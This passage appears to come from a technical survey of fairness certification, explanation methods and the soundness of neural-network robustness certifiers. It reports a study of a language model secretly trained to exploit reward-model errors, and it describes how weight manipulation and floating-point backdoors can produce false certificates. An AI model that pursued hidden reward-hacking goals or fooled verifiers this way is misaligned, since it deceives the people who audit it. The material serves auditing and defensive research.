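Correcting the ratio can violate individual fairness. Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, for example, sets a separate cut-off for each group. If the lender approves members of group A with scores above 0 and members of group B with scores above −0.1, an applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 0.18 would get a loan in group B but not in group A. A verifier would correctly report this as a violation, even though the lender introduced the separate cut-offs to make group outcomes more equal.

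### Proofs for networks and populations

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2023) verifies individual fairness across a whole range of inputs. It compares two copies of a network that receive the same inputs except for the protected attribute. It divides the input range into parts, removes neurons that stay inactive throughout a part, and passes the smaller problem to a logic solver. The solver proves that no unfair pair exists in that part, finds one, or runs out of time.

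For the lender that subtracts 0.1, with incomes fixed at 1, such a tool could prove fairness for savings up to 0.20 and above 0.25, and return an unfair pair for savings between those values. This is more useful than a single verdict because it shows which applicants the penalty affects. Biswas and Rajan tested Fairify on 25 fully connected networks for census, bank-marketing and credit data, all small enough for exact solving.

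In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, Ruoss and co-workers (2020) divide the proof between a data producer and a company that uses the data. The producer trains an encoder, a network that converts each person's record into a new set of numbers, and proves that everyone similar to a given person is encoded within an ℓ∞ distance ε of them. The company then only has to certify its classifier, which takes these numbers as input, at radius ε. For example, if changing someone's race moves their encoded record by at most 0.05, any decision with a certified radius above 0.05 is the same for every race. The company doesn't need to know which people the producer considers similar, but it has to accept the producer's definition of similarity. Ruoss and co-workers demonstrated the method on five real datasets, again with networks small enough for exact solvers.

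*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang et al., 2022) gives an upper limit on a model's average loss over any fair population that resembles the training data. A population is "fair" if each true outcome occurs at the same rate in every group. The method divides people by group and outcome, then finds the mix of these subpopulations with the highest average loss.

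Suppose a lender's error rates are 5% for reliable borrowers and 10% for defaulters in group A, and 10% and 30% in group B. Group B can make up 40–60% of the population, and 70–90% of each group would repay. The worst mix has 60% of people in B and 70% who repay, which gives an error rate of

0.4 × (0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 10%) + 0.6 × (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30%) = 12.2%.

Kang and co-workers limit how far the population mix can be from the training data, using a statistical distance instead of fixed ranges. On six real datasets, their bounds were tight when only the proportions of the subpopulations changed, and looser when the people within them could change too. The certificate limits the model's loss, so it does not guarantee any particular selection-rate ratio or protect any one applicant.

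### LLMCert-B and biased answers from language models

These proofs don't extend to current language models. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* that deterministic certifiers need access to a model's weights and become too imprecise on large models. An earlier version, *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), also rules out randomized smoothing because that method certifies only the smoothed model, which takes orders of magnitude more computation to run.

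Their alternative, LLMCert-B, estimates how often a model's answers are free of bias:

1. The user specifies a distribution of prompt sets. The prompts in a set are identical except for the group they name, such as "woman" or "man", and the group must be irrelevant to the answer.
2. The program samples n sets at random and runs the model on every prompt.
3. A bias detector, which the user chooses, compares the answers within each set and labels the set biased or unbiased.
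4. A Clopper–Pearson interval, the same kind of confidence limit that smoothing uses, bounds the probability that a new set from the distribution gets an unbiased result.

If 45 of 50 sets are unbiased, the 95% interval runs from 78% to 97%. If all 50 are unbiased, the lower bound is 93%, and raising it to 99% would take 368 unbiased sets in a row. The method needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret. Chaudhary and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's size and its fairness.

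Like the proxy certificate's guarantee, the result holds only on average, so the same harmful prompt could fail every time. Chaudhary and colleagues accept this because they expect that some prompts will always produce bias, which would make it impossible to guarantee every prompt. The interval also applies only to the chosen distribution of prompts and to the detector's judgements. If the detector misses a subtle stereotype, LLMCert-B counts those answers as unbiased, and more samples only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

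*Lumos* (2025) applies certification to a wider range of language-model properties, such as counterfactual bias and accuracy on multiple-choice questions about which drug treats one disease but is unsafe for another.

### Causal counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and co-workers (2017) use "counterfactual" in a stronger sense in *Counterfactual Fairness*. They ask what the model would have decided about a person who had belonged to another group, with everything that group membership affects changed accordingly. A model is counterfactually fair if the probability of each decision stays the same:

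P(decision if the group had been a | x, a) = P(decision if the group had been a′ | x, a),

where x and a are the person's actual features and group. Calculating the right-hand side takes a causal model and three steps. The analyst infers the person's unobserved background characteristics from x and a, changes the group to a′, and recalculates the features that depend on it.

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant from group B with an income of 1 and savings of 0.1, and discrimination elsewhere has reduced the savings of everyone in B by 0.3. Without that discrimination, the applicant would have savings of 0.4 and a score of 0.4, so the lender would approve the loan. The refusal is therefore unfair in the causal sense.

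No tool that examines only the loan score could find this. The score doesn't use group membership, so changing the group alone has no effect, and a verifier would certify the refusal as individually fair. A counterfactual search would correctly find that the model approves the applicant at savings just above 0.20, but it would not show why the applicant's savings are low. LLMCert-B draws on Kusner and co-workers' idea, but it too changes only the group named in the prompt and uses no causal model of people's lives.

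The weakness of the causal definition is that its result depends on assumptions that the data may not settle. If discrimination had reduced B's savings by 0.05 instead of 0.3, the same applicant would have had savings of 0.15 without discrimination, and the lender would still have refused. Two analysts who agree on all the model's decisions and robustness radii could therefore still disagree about whether this refusal was fair.

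## Explanation toolkits tested on models with known faults

Explanation toolkits report feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed to a decision. Nobody knows the correct attributions for an ordinary network, so the most informative tests check whether an explanation reveals a fault that researchers planted in the model. For example, the model might be a classifier trained to tell dogs from birds by the background.

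### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the model near one input with a simpler model that people can read:

1. It makes many random variants of the input. For a photograph, it blanks out patches.
2. It runs the model on every variant.
3. It gives more weight to variants that are closer to the original.
4. It fits a linear formula to the results. The coefficients are the attributions.

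SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, is based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the change in the model's score between a baseline, such as the average applicant, and the actual input. A feature's Shapley value is the change in score when that feature switches from its baseline value to its actual value, averaged over every order in which the features could be switched one at a time. With d features there are 2ᵈ combinations to evaluate, so the software usually evaluates only a sample of them.

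The SHAP library computes these values for any model. IBM's AI Explainability 360 includes LIME, SHAP and several other methods. Captum, Meta's library for PyTorch networks, includes LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods. It also includes a few adversarial attacks, which can give an upper bound on the robustness radius, but its attributions give no bound.

### Attributions for the loan applicant

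Near the applicant at (1, 0.5), the loan score equals 2·x2 − 0.4, so its gradient is (0, 2).

Calculating Shapley values with the average applicant (0, 0) as the baseline requires four scores: −0.4 at (0, 0), −0.4 at (1, 0), 0.1 at (0, 0.5) and 0.6 at (1, 0.5). Changing income from 0 to 1 adds nothing if income changes first and 0.5 if it changes after savings, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. Changing savings from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.5 if savings change first and 1.0 if they change after income, so their value is 0.75. The two values add up to 1.0, the full rise from −0.4 to 0.6.

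The table also includes integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and a simple form of LIME that fits a linear formula to many variants with Gaussian noise:

| Method | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 2 |
| LIME, noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| LIME, noise with standard deviation 0.5 | 0.22 | 1.74 |
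| Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 1 |

Every row is correct by its own definition, but the methods differ on whether income matters. None shows that the decision flips at a distance of 0.30. A reader could divide the score by the gradient for savings and get 0.6/2 = 0.30, but this is right only because the score is linear over that distance. For income, the same division gives no finite answer, yet changing income alone by 1.1 reverses the approval.

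A planted fault makes the problem worse. Suppose the model again refuses anyone with savings between 0.489 and 0.491. The applicant's radius falls to 0.009, but the gradient at the applicant stays at (0, 2). The Shapley values don't change either, because they are calculated by running the model at only four points, all outside the faulty band.

### Four faults in image classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested 15 attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, on image networks. For images, the attributions form a heat map over the pixels. The researchers created four kinds of fault:

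- They pasted all birds onto sky and all dogs onto bamboo forest. The resulting network sorted 97% of empty backgrounds into the matching animal class. Most heat maps did highlight the background.
- They flipped 10% of the training labels. The heat map for a mislabelled image looked much the same whether the network had learned from the right label or the wrong one, with an SSIM similarity of 0.73 to 0.99.
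- They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. Guided backpropagation and related methods, which alter how gradients pass back through the network, produced almost the same heat maps afterwards.
- They gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other things, such as digits. For the plain gradient, the heat maps from a digit network and a clothing network had an SSIM of 0.70, but the two networks' rankings of the pixels had a correlation of only 0.001.

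The result for backgrounds is the most favourable to the toolkits. LIME scored 0.59 and SHAP 0.58 against an ideal map that marks the whole background and nothing else, while a random map scores almost 0. A more lenient comparison gave LIME 0.88 and SHAP 0.78, but its reference map includes each method's own heat map of the empty background, so a high score partly reflects similarity to the method's own output.

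Fifty-four people then played the role of quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw images, predictions and heat maps from one of three gradient methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model, 2, 2 and 3 for the model with the background fault, and 1, 2 and 1 for the model trained on wrong labels. Participants rejected models most firmly when the predictions were visibly wrong, and said they had relied on those predictions. With the background fault, most noticed that the heat map highlighted an unexpected part of the picture, but some recommended the model anyway.

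### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

The researchers in that experiment knew where to look, but Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user doesn't. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class in each training set. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if the figure stayed below 10% for every signal and class.

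The table shows how closely each heat map of a tagged image matched an ideal map that marks only the tag. For the sound networks, a high score is a false alarm:

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty | Hand X-rays, sound | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
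| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the attributions for the two kinds of network were almost impossible to tell apart. The plain gradient marked the tag slightly more clearly for the network that ignored it. A conspicuous tag apparently receives attribution whether or not the decision depends on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, which has no edges to highlight.

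A user who doesn't suspect the tag may only look at images without one. On such images, the heat maps of faulty and sound networks differed, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. But a heat map can't mark a tag that isn't in the image, and a user with only one network has no sound version to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that explanations often contain substantial information about an unknown shortcut, but in patterns that people usually can't perceive.

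The 2022 study also included 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. They saw explanations from SmoothGrad, from a ranking of the most influential training images, or from TCAV, which tests whether a model relies on a concept that the user supplies through examples. A control group saw only predictions. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, the median rating of the faulty model was 3 with each explanation method and 4 in the control group. The explanations made people more cautious, but no group's median amounted to a rejection. Users of the training-image ranking also gave the sound model a median of 3, so their median rating did not distinguish the two models. After a warning, only the TCAV group rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2.

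### Shortcuts that explanations did reveal

Explanations have exposed real shortcuts too. In 2019, Lapuschkin and co-workers found that heat maps for a horse classifier often highlighted a photographer's source tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the training data had this tag. When the researchers removed it from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier reported a horse. They also developed a way to group thousands of heat maps by similarity, which makes unusual strategies stand out even if nobody suspected them.

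In 2016, Ribeiro and co-workers tested LIME on a classifier with a planted fault. They trained it to separate wolves from huskies using pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow. Of 27 students with some training in machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing its predictions, and 3 did after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25.

These successes are more consistent with the less encouraging experiments than they first seem. The tags and snow were visible in the pictures examined. In the horse case, researchers used the heat map to choose what to change in the picture, then ran the model again. This counterfactual test provided the conclusive evidence.

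In a comparable test in 2025, Marks and co-workers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective: exploiting errors in the reward models that score its answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, using a mix of interpretability tools, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team did not find it and, like most users of a commercial model, could only query the model.

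### Impossibility theorems for attribution

Better software would not fully solve the problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit for every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's own function.

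To illustrate the proof, suppose a score depends only on savings, and is −0.4 at the baseline of 0 and 0.6 at the applicant's savings of 0.5. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference, 1.0. The score may still be rising at 0.5, or it may have peaked at savings of 0.4 and be falling. An applicant who learns that savings contributed +1.0 therefore can't tell whether saving more would help. In general, a model can combine any behaviour near the input with any attribution value, because its score can change as needed elsewhere between the baseline and the input.

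The theorem turns this into a statement about tests. Suppose a user has to decide from the attributions alone which of two behaviours a model has near an input. Specificity is the guaranteed chance of accepting the first behaviour when it is present, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of rejecting it when the second is present. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin toss also achieves a total of 1. The result requires a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood in question and a class of models, such as ReLU networks, that includes simple piecewise linear functions.

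These guarantees must hold for the worst model in the class, which training might never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied random and trained models. They prove that, for a family of very simple random polynomials, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the true local slope in 25–50% of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The image tests are harsh because they concern single pixels, while people normally read a heat map by region.

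The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient because the gradient doesn't depend on the baseline. The gradient always gives the right answer for a small enough change, as it does for the loan applicant's savings, but it doesn't show how small the change must be.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a plainer method: change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the model's Lipschitz constant is at most L, the feature can move by δ, and the smallest effect worth detecting is c. After n runs at random values, the chance of detecting an effect is at least

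1 − (1 − 2c/(Lδ))ⁿ,

with no false alarms. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and c = 0.01, five runs give 92%. For a watermark of ten pixels that can all change together, it takes about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%. The guarantee depends on knowing L, the same constant that Lipschitz certificates have to bound. In the faulty loan model, L is enormous, and a handful of runs would probably miss the refused band, as CLEVER's samples do.

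### Irrelevant features with large Shapley values

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva criticise Shapley values on different grounds. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values alone determine the model's decision. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives examples in which an exact Shapley value is zero for a relevant feature, or larger for an irrelevant feature than for a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

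A small artificial model has the same defect. It grades applicants from 0 to 4 using two facts. Anyone with a steady job gets grade 1. Without a job, an applicant gets 0 with a savings account and 4 without one. For an applicant with both, the job alone fixes the grade, so the account is irrelevant. If all four combinations are equally common, the average grade is 1.5. It becomes 1 once the job is known, 0.5 once only the account is known, and 1 when both are known. The Shapley values are

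job: ½[(1 − 1.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0,

account: ½[(0.5 − 1.5) + (1 − 1)] = −0.5.

All of the attribution goes to the irrelevant feature.

One reply is that the two concepts answer different questions. Having an account lowers the average grade across this population, and −0.5 is a fair summary of that effect. It misleads only someone who wants to know what secured this applicant's grade, though many people read such numbers that way. In 2024, Huang and Marques-Silva, working with Olivier Letoffe, narrowed their criticism. They attributed the failures to SHAP's choice of payoff, the average model output, and proposed other payoffs to which Shapley's rule can apply without these errors.

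### Sets of features that provably fix a decision

Huang and Marques-Silva's definition of relevance comes from formal explanation, which replaces scores with a set of features and a proof that, if those features keep their values, no permitted change to the others alters the decision. The set is minimal if removing any one feature breaks this guarantee. A minimal set need not be the smallest such set, which usually takes too much computation to find.

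Most recent methods limit the permitted changes to a size ε, as robustness certificates do. For the loan applicant under ℓ∞, the explanation depends on ε:

- Below 0.30, no change alters the approval, so the set is empty.
- From 0.30 up to 1.1, the set contains savings alone. If savings stay at 0.5, income can fall by anything less than 1.1 without a refusal.
- From 1.1 upwards, the set contains both features.

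The set changes at two points, which are the distances that the attributions failed to show. This kind of explanation also exposes the planted fault. At ε = 0.01, the sound model's explanation is empty, but the faulty model's must include savings because a drop of 0.01 in savings leads to a refusal.

Formal explanations and counterexamples determine each other. If a counterexample changes only features a and b, every valid explanation must include a or b, since otherwise the counterexample would still be possible with the explanation's features held fixed. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) states that the minimal explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive example (a set of features whose change can flip the decision). For instance, if {a, b} and {c} are the only minimal contrastive examples, the minimal explanations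 are {a, c} and {b, c}. The reverse also holds, so the minimal contrastive examples are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every explanation.

The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) reports that Ignatiev and co-workers proved a first version of the result in 2019, relating counterexamples to explanations that hold across all inputs. Their version for single decisions followed in 2020. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the idea back to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faults in machines. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) extends the result to changes of limited size.

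The duality is useful in practice because attacks are much faster to compute than proofs. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) describes a program that generates batches of adversarial examples with few changed words. Each example narrows the set of possible explanations, which reduces the number of verifier queries.

### VeriX and its running time

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies this approach to image networks. It goes through the pixels one at a time, using a neural-network verifier to check whether the decision stays the same under every change of up to ε in the current pixel and all the pixels already left out of the explanation. If so, it leaves the current pixel out too. If not, it adds the pixel to the explanation, and the verifier's counterexample becomes a counterfactual for that pixel. It also adds the pixel when the check is inconclusive,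 so the guarantee still holds but the explanation may be larger than necessary.

The results for handwritten digits use ε = 5% and those for traffic signs ε = 0.5%. Anchors is an earlier method that looks for image regions that nearly fix the decision:

| Method | Digits, pixels | Digits, time | Traffic signs, pixels | Traffic signs, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 181 | 175 s | 357 | 854 s |
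| Anchors | 495 | 13 s | 558 | 26 s |
| LIME | 433 | 9 s | 453 | 8 s |

Wu and colleagues also overlaid each Anchors explanation with up to 1,000 other images. The prediction stayed the same throughout for only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations. VeriX's explanations are guaranteed only for changes of 5% or 0.5%, and overlaying an image changes far more than that. The test therefore shows that Anchors lacks a guarantee, but not that VeriX's explanations would pass it.

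The order of the pixels also matters. With a random order, the average digit explanation grew from 181 pixels to 294. A minimal explanation is one of many, so a pixel's absence from it doesn't prove that the pixel is irrelevant in general.

The small ε also limits what these proofs can show about planted shortcuts. If a hospital tag is outside the explanation, slightly changing its brightness provably won't change the prediction while the explanation's pixels stay fixed. But removing the tag could change its pixels from white to black, and a proof for changes of up to 5% doesn't cover that.

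### Faster successors

Later programs are mainly designed to make fewer or easier verifier queries. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, which tests pixels in batches and splits a batch only when the proof fails. On a convolutional network for digits, batching and a better pixel order cut the average time from 439 to 42 seconds. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, the average explanation shrank from 569 to 355 pixels.

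They also found that the size of an explanation can signal an error. For one digit network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones. A simple classifier given the explanation's size and the network's confidence recognised wrong predictions with 82% accuracy on digits and 73% on traffic signs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses a smaller, simplified network to compute explanations that are also valid for the original network, then refines them. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reuses work from one verifier query in the next. On a traffic-sign network with 100 hidden neurons, its program FaVeX took 30 seconds per image, compared with 477 for VeriX+'s batch method on the same verifier.

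Explaining larger networks is still very slow. On a convolutional network with 230,000 ReLU units, a standard explanation took more than seven hours per CIFAR-10 image, averaged over three images. It contained 731 pixels. The program included every one because the verifier ran out of time, and it found no counterexamples. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban therefore propose a definition that separates undecided pixels from those with a counterexample, and lets the undecided ones keep varying. With this definition, the program took under two hours per image and found counterexamples for 467 of 733 pixels.

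*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses linear relaxation instead of exact verification in its main stage. Two pixels can each be harmless alone but flip the decision together, so a program can't release pixels in bulk after checking each one separately. FAME bounds each pixel's worst contribution to a rival class's score, adds up these bounds, and releases pixels as long as the total can't overturn the decision. On a convolutional traffic-sign network, it took 7.4 seconds for an average of 322 pixels, compared with 185 seconds and 338 pixels for VeriX+.

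FAME's sets are valid but not guaranteed to be minimal. A final VeriX+ run ensures minimality but raises the time to 138 seconds. Boumazouza and colleagues report consistently smaller explanations, but on the fully connected traffic-sign network they were larger, at 333 pixels against 313. They also produced formal explanations for a small residual network on CIFAR-10, an architecture that exact methods had not been able to handle.

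## Errors in the certifying software

A certificate is a theorem about real numbers, but the network and the certifier both round their results. The common float32 format stores about seven significant digits, which is enough for a loan score of 0.6, but near one million, consecutive values are 1/16 apart.

Suppose a programmer adds 1,000,000 to the loan score and subtracts it again before the decision. In exact arithmetic the score is unchanged, so an exact verifier still certifies the applicant at (1, 0.5) for every change below 0.30. But in float32, adding the million rounds the score to the nearest sixteenth. If savings fall to 0.21, the exact score is 0.02 but the computed score is 0, so the lender refuses the loan. The running program's true radius is about 0.284, so a certificate at 0.29 is false.

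Rounding inside the certifier can also produce false certificates. Programming mistakes can too, as some wrong results in the yearly verification contest show.

### Three flaws in a published certifier

GloRo (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) trains networks for robustness and certifies them with Lipschitz constants. It estimates a constant L for each pair of classes and certifies an input at ε if the top class's score exceeds every other class's score by more than L·ε. The check is simple, but in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three ways to obtain false certificates from the released program.

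The most damaging flaw is in the calculation of L. To estimate how much a layer can stretch a change, GloRo repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the layer's weights and their transpose. After each step, it divides the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹. This is meant to bring the vector back to length 1, and the added 10⁻⁹ prevents division by zero. If the weights are small, the length can be well below 10⁻⁹. The division then leaves the vector much shorter than 1, and the estimate of L comes out too low. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, GloRo's estimate was 0.0000094.

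To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. The two changes cancel out, so the network's decisions and true robustness stayed the same. But GloRo now reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set, so the network's true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

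Another error is in how GloRo handles ties. An input whose top two classes have equal scores is on the decision boundary, so its radius is 0. When selecting the closest rival, GloRo's code should exclude only the winning class, but it excludes every class with the winning score. If all the scores are equal, no rival remains and GloRo certifies the input at any ε. An attacker who knows the weights can find such an input by gradient descent. Tobler and colleagues did so for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

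The remaining flaw comes from floating-point arithmetic. For weights of about 10⁻³⁸, near the bottom of float32's range, GloRo computes a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certifies every output at every distance.

All three flaws require unusual weights or inputs, so users would seldom encounter them by chance. Someone who publishes a model online could use the first flaw to mislead anyone who checks the model's robustness with GloRo. Choosing the starting weights can be enough, because the flaw can survive robust training.

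### Why power iteration overstates the radius

Repeatedly multiplying a trial vector in this way is called power iteration, and it would be unsafe even without the bug. Its estimate is the factor by which the layer stretches the current vector. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest such factor over all vectors, so the estimate can only approach it from below. Because the certified radius is the margin divided by L, an estimate that is too low gives a radius that is too large.

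Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration instead, which approaches the constant from above. It works on the weight matrix M itself and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀM, which squares the Lipschitz constant each time. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is never smaller than that constant. Taking n square roots after n steps therefore gives an upper bound for the original layer:

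L ≤ ‖Mₙ‖^(1/2ⁿ), where M₀ = M, Mₙ₊₁ = MₙᵀMₙ and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm.

Take the simpler loan score ReLU(2·x2) − 0.4, and suppose its first layer doubles savings and leaves income unchanged. The true constant is 2, and the applicant with a score of 0.6 has a radius of 0.30. With a trial vector of (1, 1), the two methods give:

| Steps | L, power iteration | Certified radius | L, Gram iteration | Certified radius |
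|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 0.3795 | 2.236 | 0.2683 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 0.3068 | 2.031 | 0.2955 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 0.3004 | 2.001 | 0.2999 |

Both methods converge quickly here, but every radius from power iteration is too large. With a starting vector of (1, 0), which changes only income, power iteration would give L = 1 at every step and certify a radius of 0.60. A random starting vector makes such a large error unlikely but doesn't remove the bias.

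Brau and colleagues note that this problem affects several Lipschitz methods. They add that LipNeXt trains in reduced-precision arithmetic to save time, so the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on rounding throughout the process.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement for GloRo's certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematically whether code meets its specification. The specification is that if the program certifies an output at ε, no input within ε of the original gets a different class. The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra.

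The program calculates with exact fractions, so it has no rounding errors of its own. To keep the fractions short, it cuts matrix entries off after 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error. It first computes the Lipschitz bounds, once per network, then checks each output in about 8 milliseconds. The table compares it with GloRo on networks trained with GloRo's own method:

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Certified, Dafny | Certified, GloRo | Certified accuracy, Dafny | Time to compute bounds |
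|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.76% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 83.65% | 83.70% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.12% | 46.42% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

The proven program loses almost no certificates, which also suggests that GloRo's figures for honestly trained networks were about right. A larger drawback is that the Dafny program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without constant terms. Its 35.95% on CIFAR-10 is far below LipNeXt's 81.7% at the same radius. Its specification also assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic, so a false certificate like the one in the loan example is still possible.

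### False certificates from exact verifiers and smoothing

Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable to rounding in the network because they certify right up to the decision boundary. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, in three steps:

1. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just certify it.
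2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brought the image closest to another class.
3. They added random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel until rounding errors tipped the decision.

They tried this on 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, running the same network in five ways on CPUs and GPUs. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial example that MIPVerify had ruled out. Of these 82 cases, 66 were on CIFAR-10. One fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32, so whether a certificate holds can depend on which library routine runs the network.

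The looser CROWN certifier proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Its imprecision provided a safety margin here, but Jia and Rinard also obtained a false certificate from CROWN when they chose the network's design and weights themselves. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) likewise constructs networks whose actual robustness differs from the robustness that a complete verifier computes.

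Randomized smoothing has a similar weakness, because its theorem assumes infinite-precision arithmetic. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, show a case in which it certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example lies at a distance of 0.8. They also produced false certificates for CIFAR-10. Their corrected method is about as fast as the original when inputs take a limited set of values, as pixels do. Its certificates were very similar to the uncorrected ones for the image classifiers they tested, so rounding has probably not distorted ordinary smoothing results much.

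### Accidental and deliberate failures

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from the Dafny program, which Murray had helped write. The search found 30 for each of the three networks in the table above, all at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. An attack on the certified test images at the networks' standard radii found none. Running the networks in float16, which stores only about three significant digits, raised the affected radii to between 0.0004 and 0.009, still far below the standard ones.

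The results changed when Murray altered the weights of the MNIST network, adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer, much as in the loan example. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the Dafny program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates for Fashion-MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of all certificates.

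Rounding is therefore a minor concern at ordinary radii for a lender who trains a network honestly and runs it in float32. The risk is greater for a lender who accepts a network from a stranger, because neither accuracy tests nor an exact-arithmetic certifier would reveal the manipulation.

Testing the network on another machine may not reveal a backdoor either. Murray describes how Szász and co-workers planted backdoors that depend on how a computer runs the network, such as the order in which it adds numbers. In float32, adding 0.02 to 1,000,000 and then subtracting 1,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 0.02. With such a backdoor, the same loan model could refuse an applicant on one computer and approve them on another.

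### Certifying the network as it runs

One remedy is to require a larger margin that allows for rounding. Murray's new certifier approves an input only if, for every rival class,

margin − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at any permitted input. The check needs both because the Lipschitz constant L applies only to exact scores, while the program computes a rounded score at the original input and must guarantee the rounded score at every permitted input. In the loan example with the added million, the computed score is 0.625, and subtracting Lε = 2 × 0.29 = 0.58 leaves 0.045. Each rounding error can reach 1/32, or about 0.031, so together they can exceed 0.045, and the certificate correctly fails.

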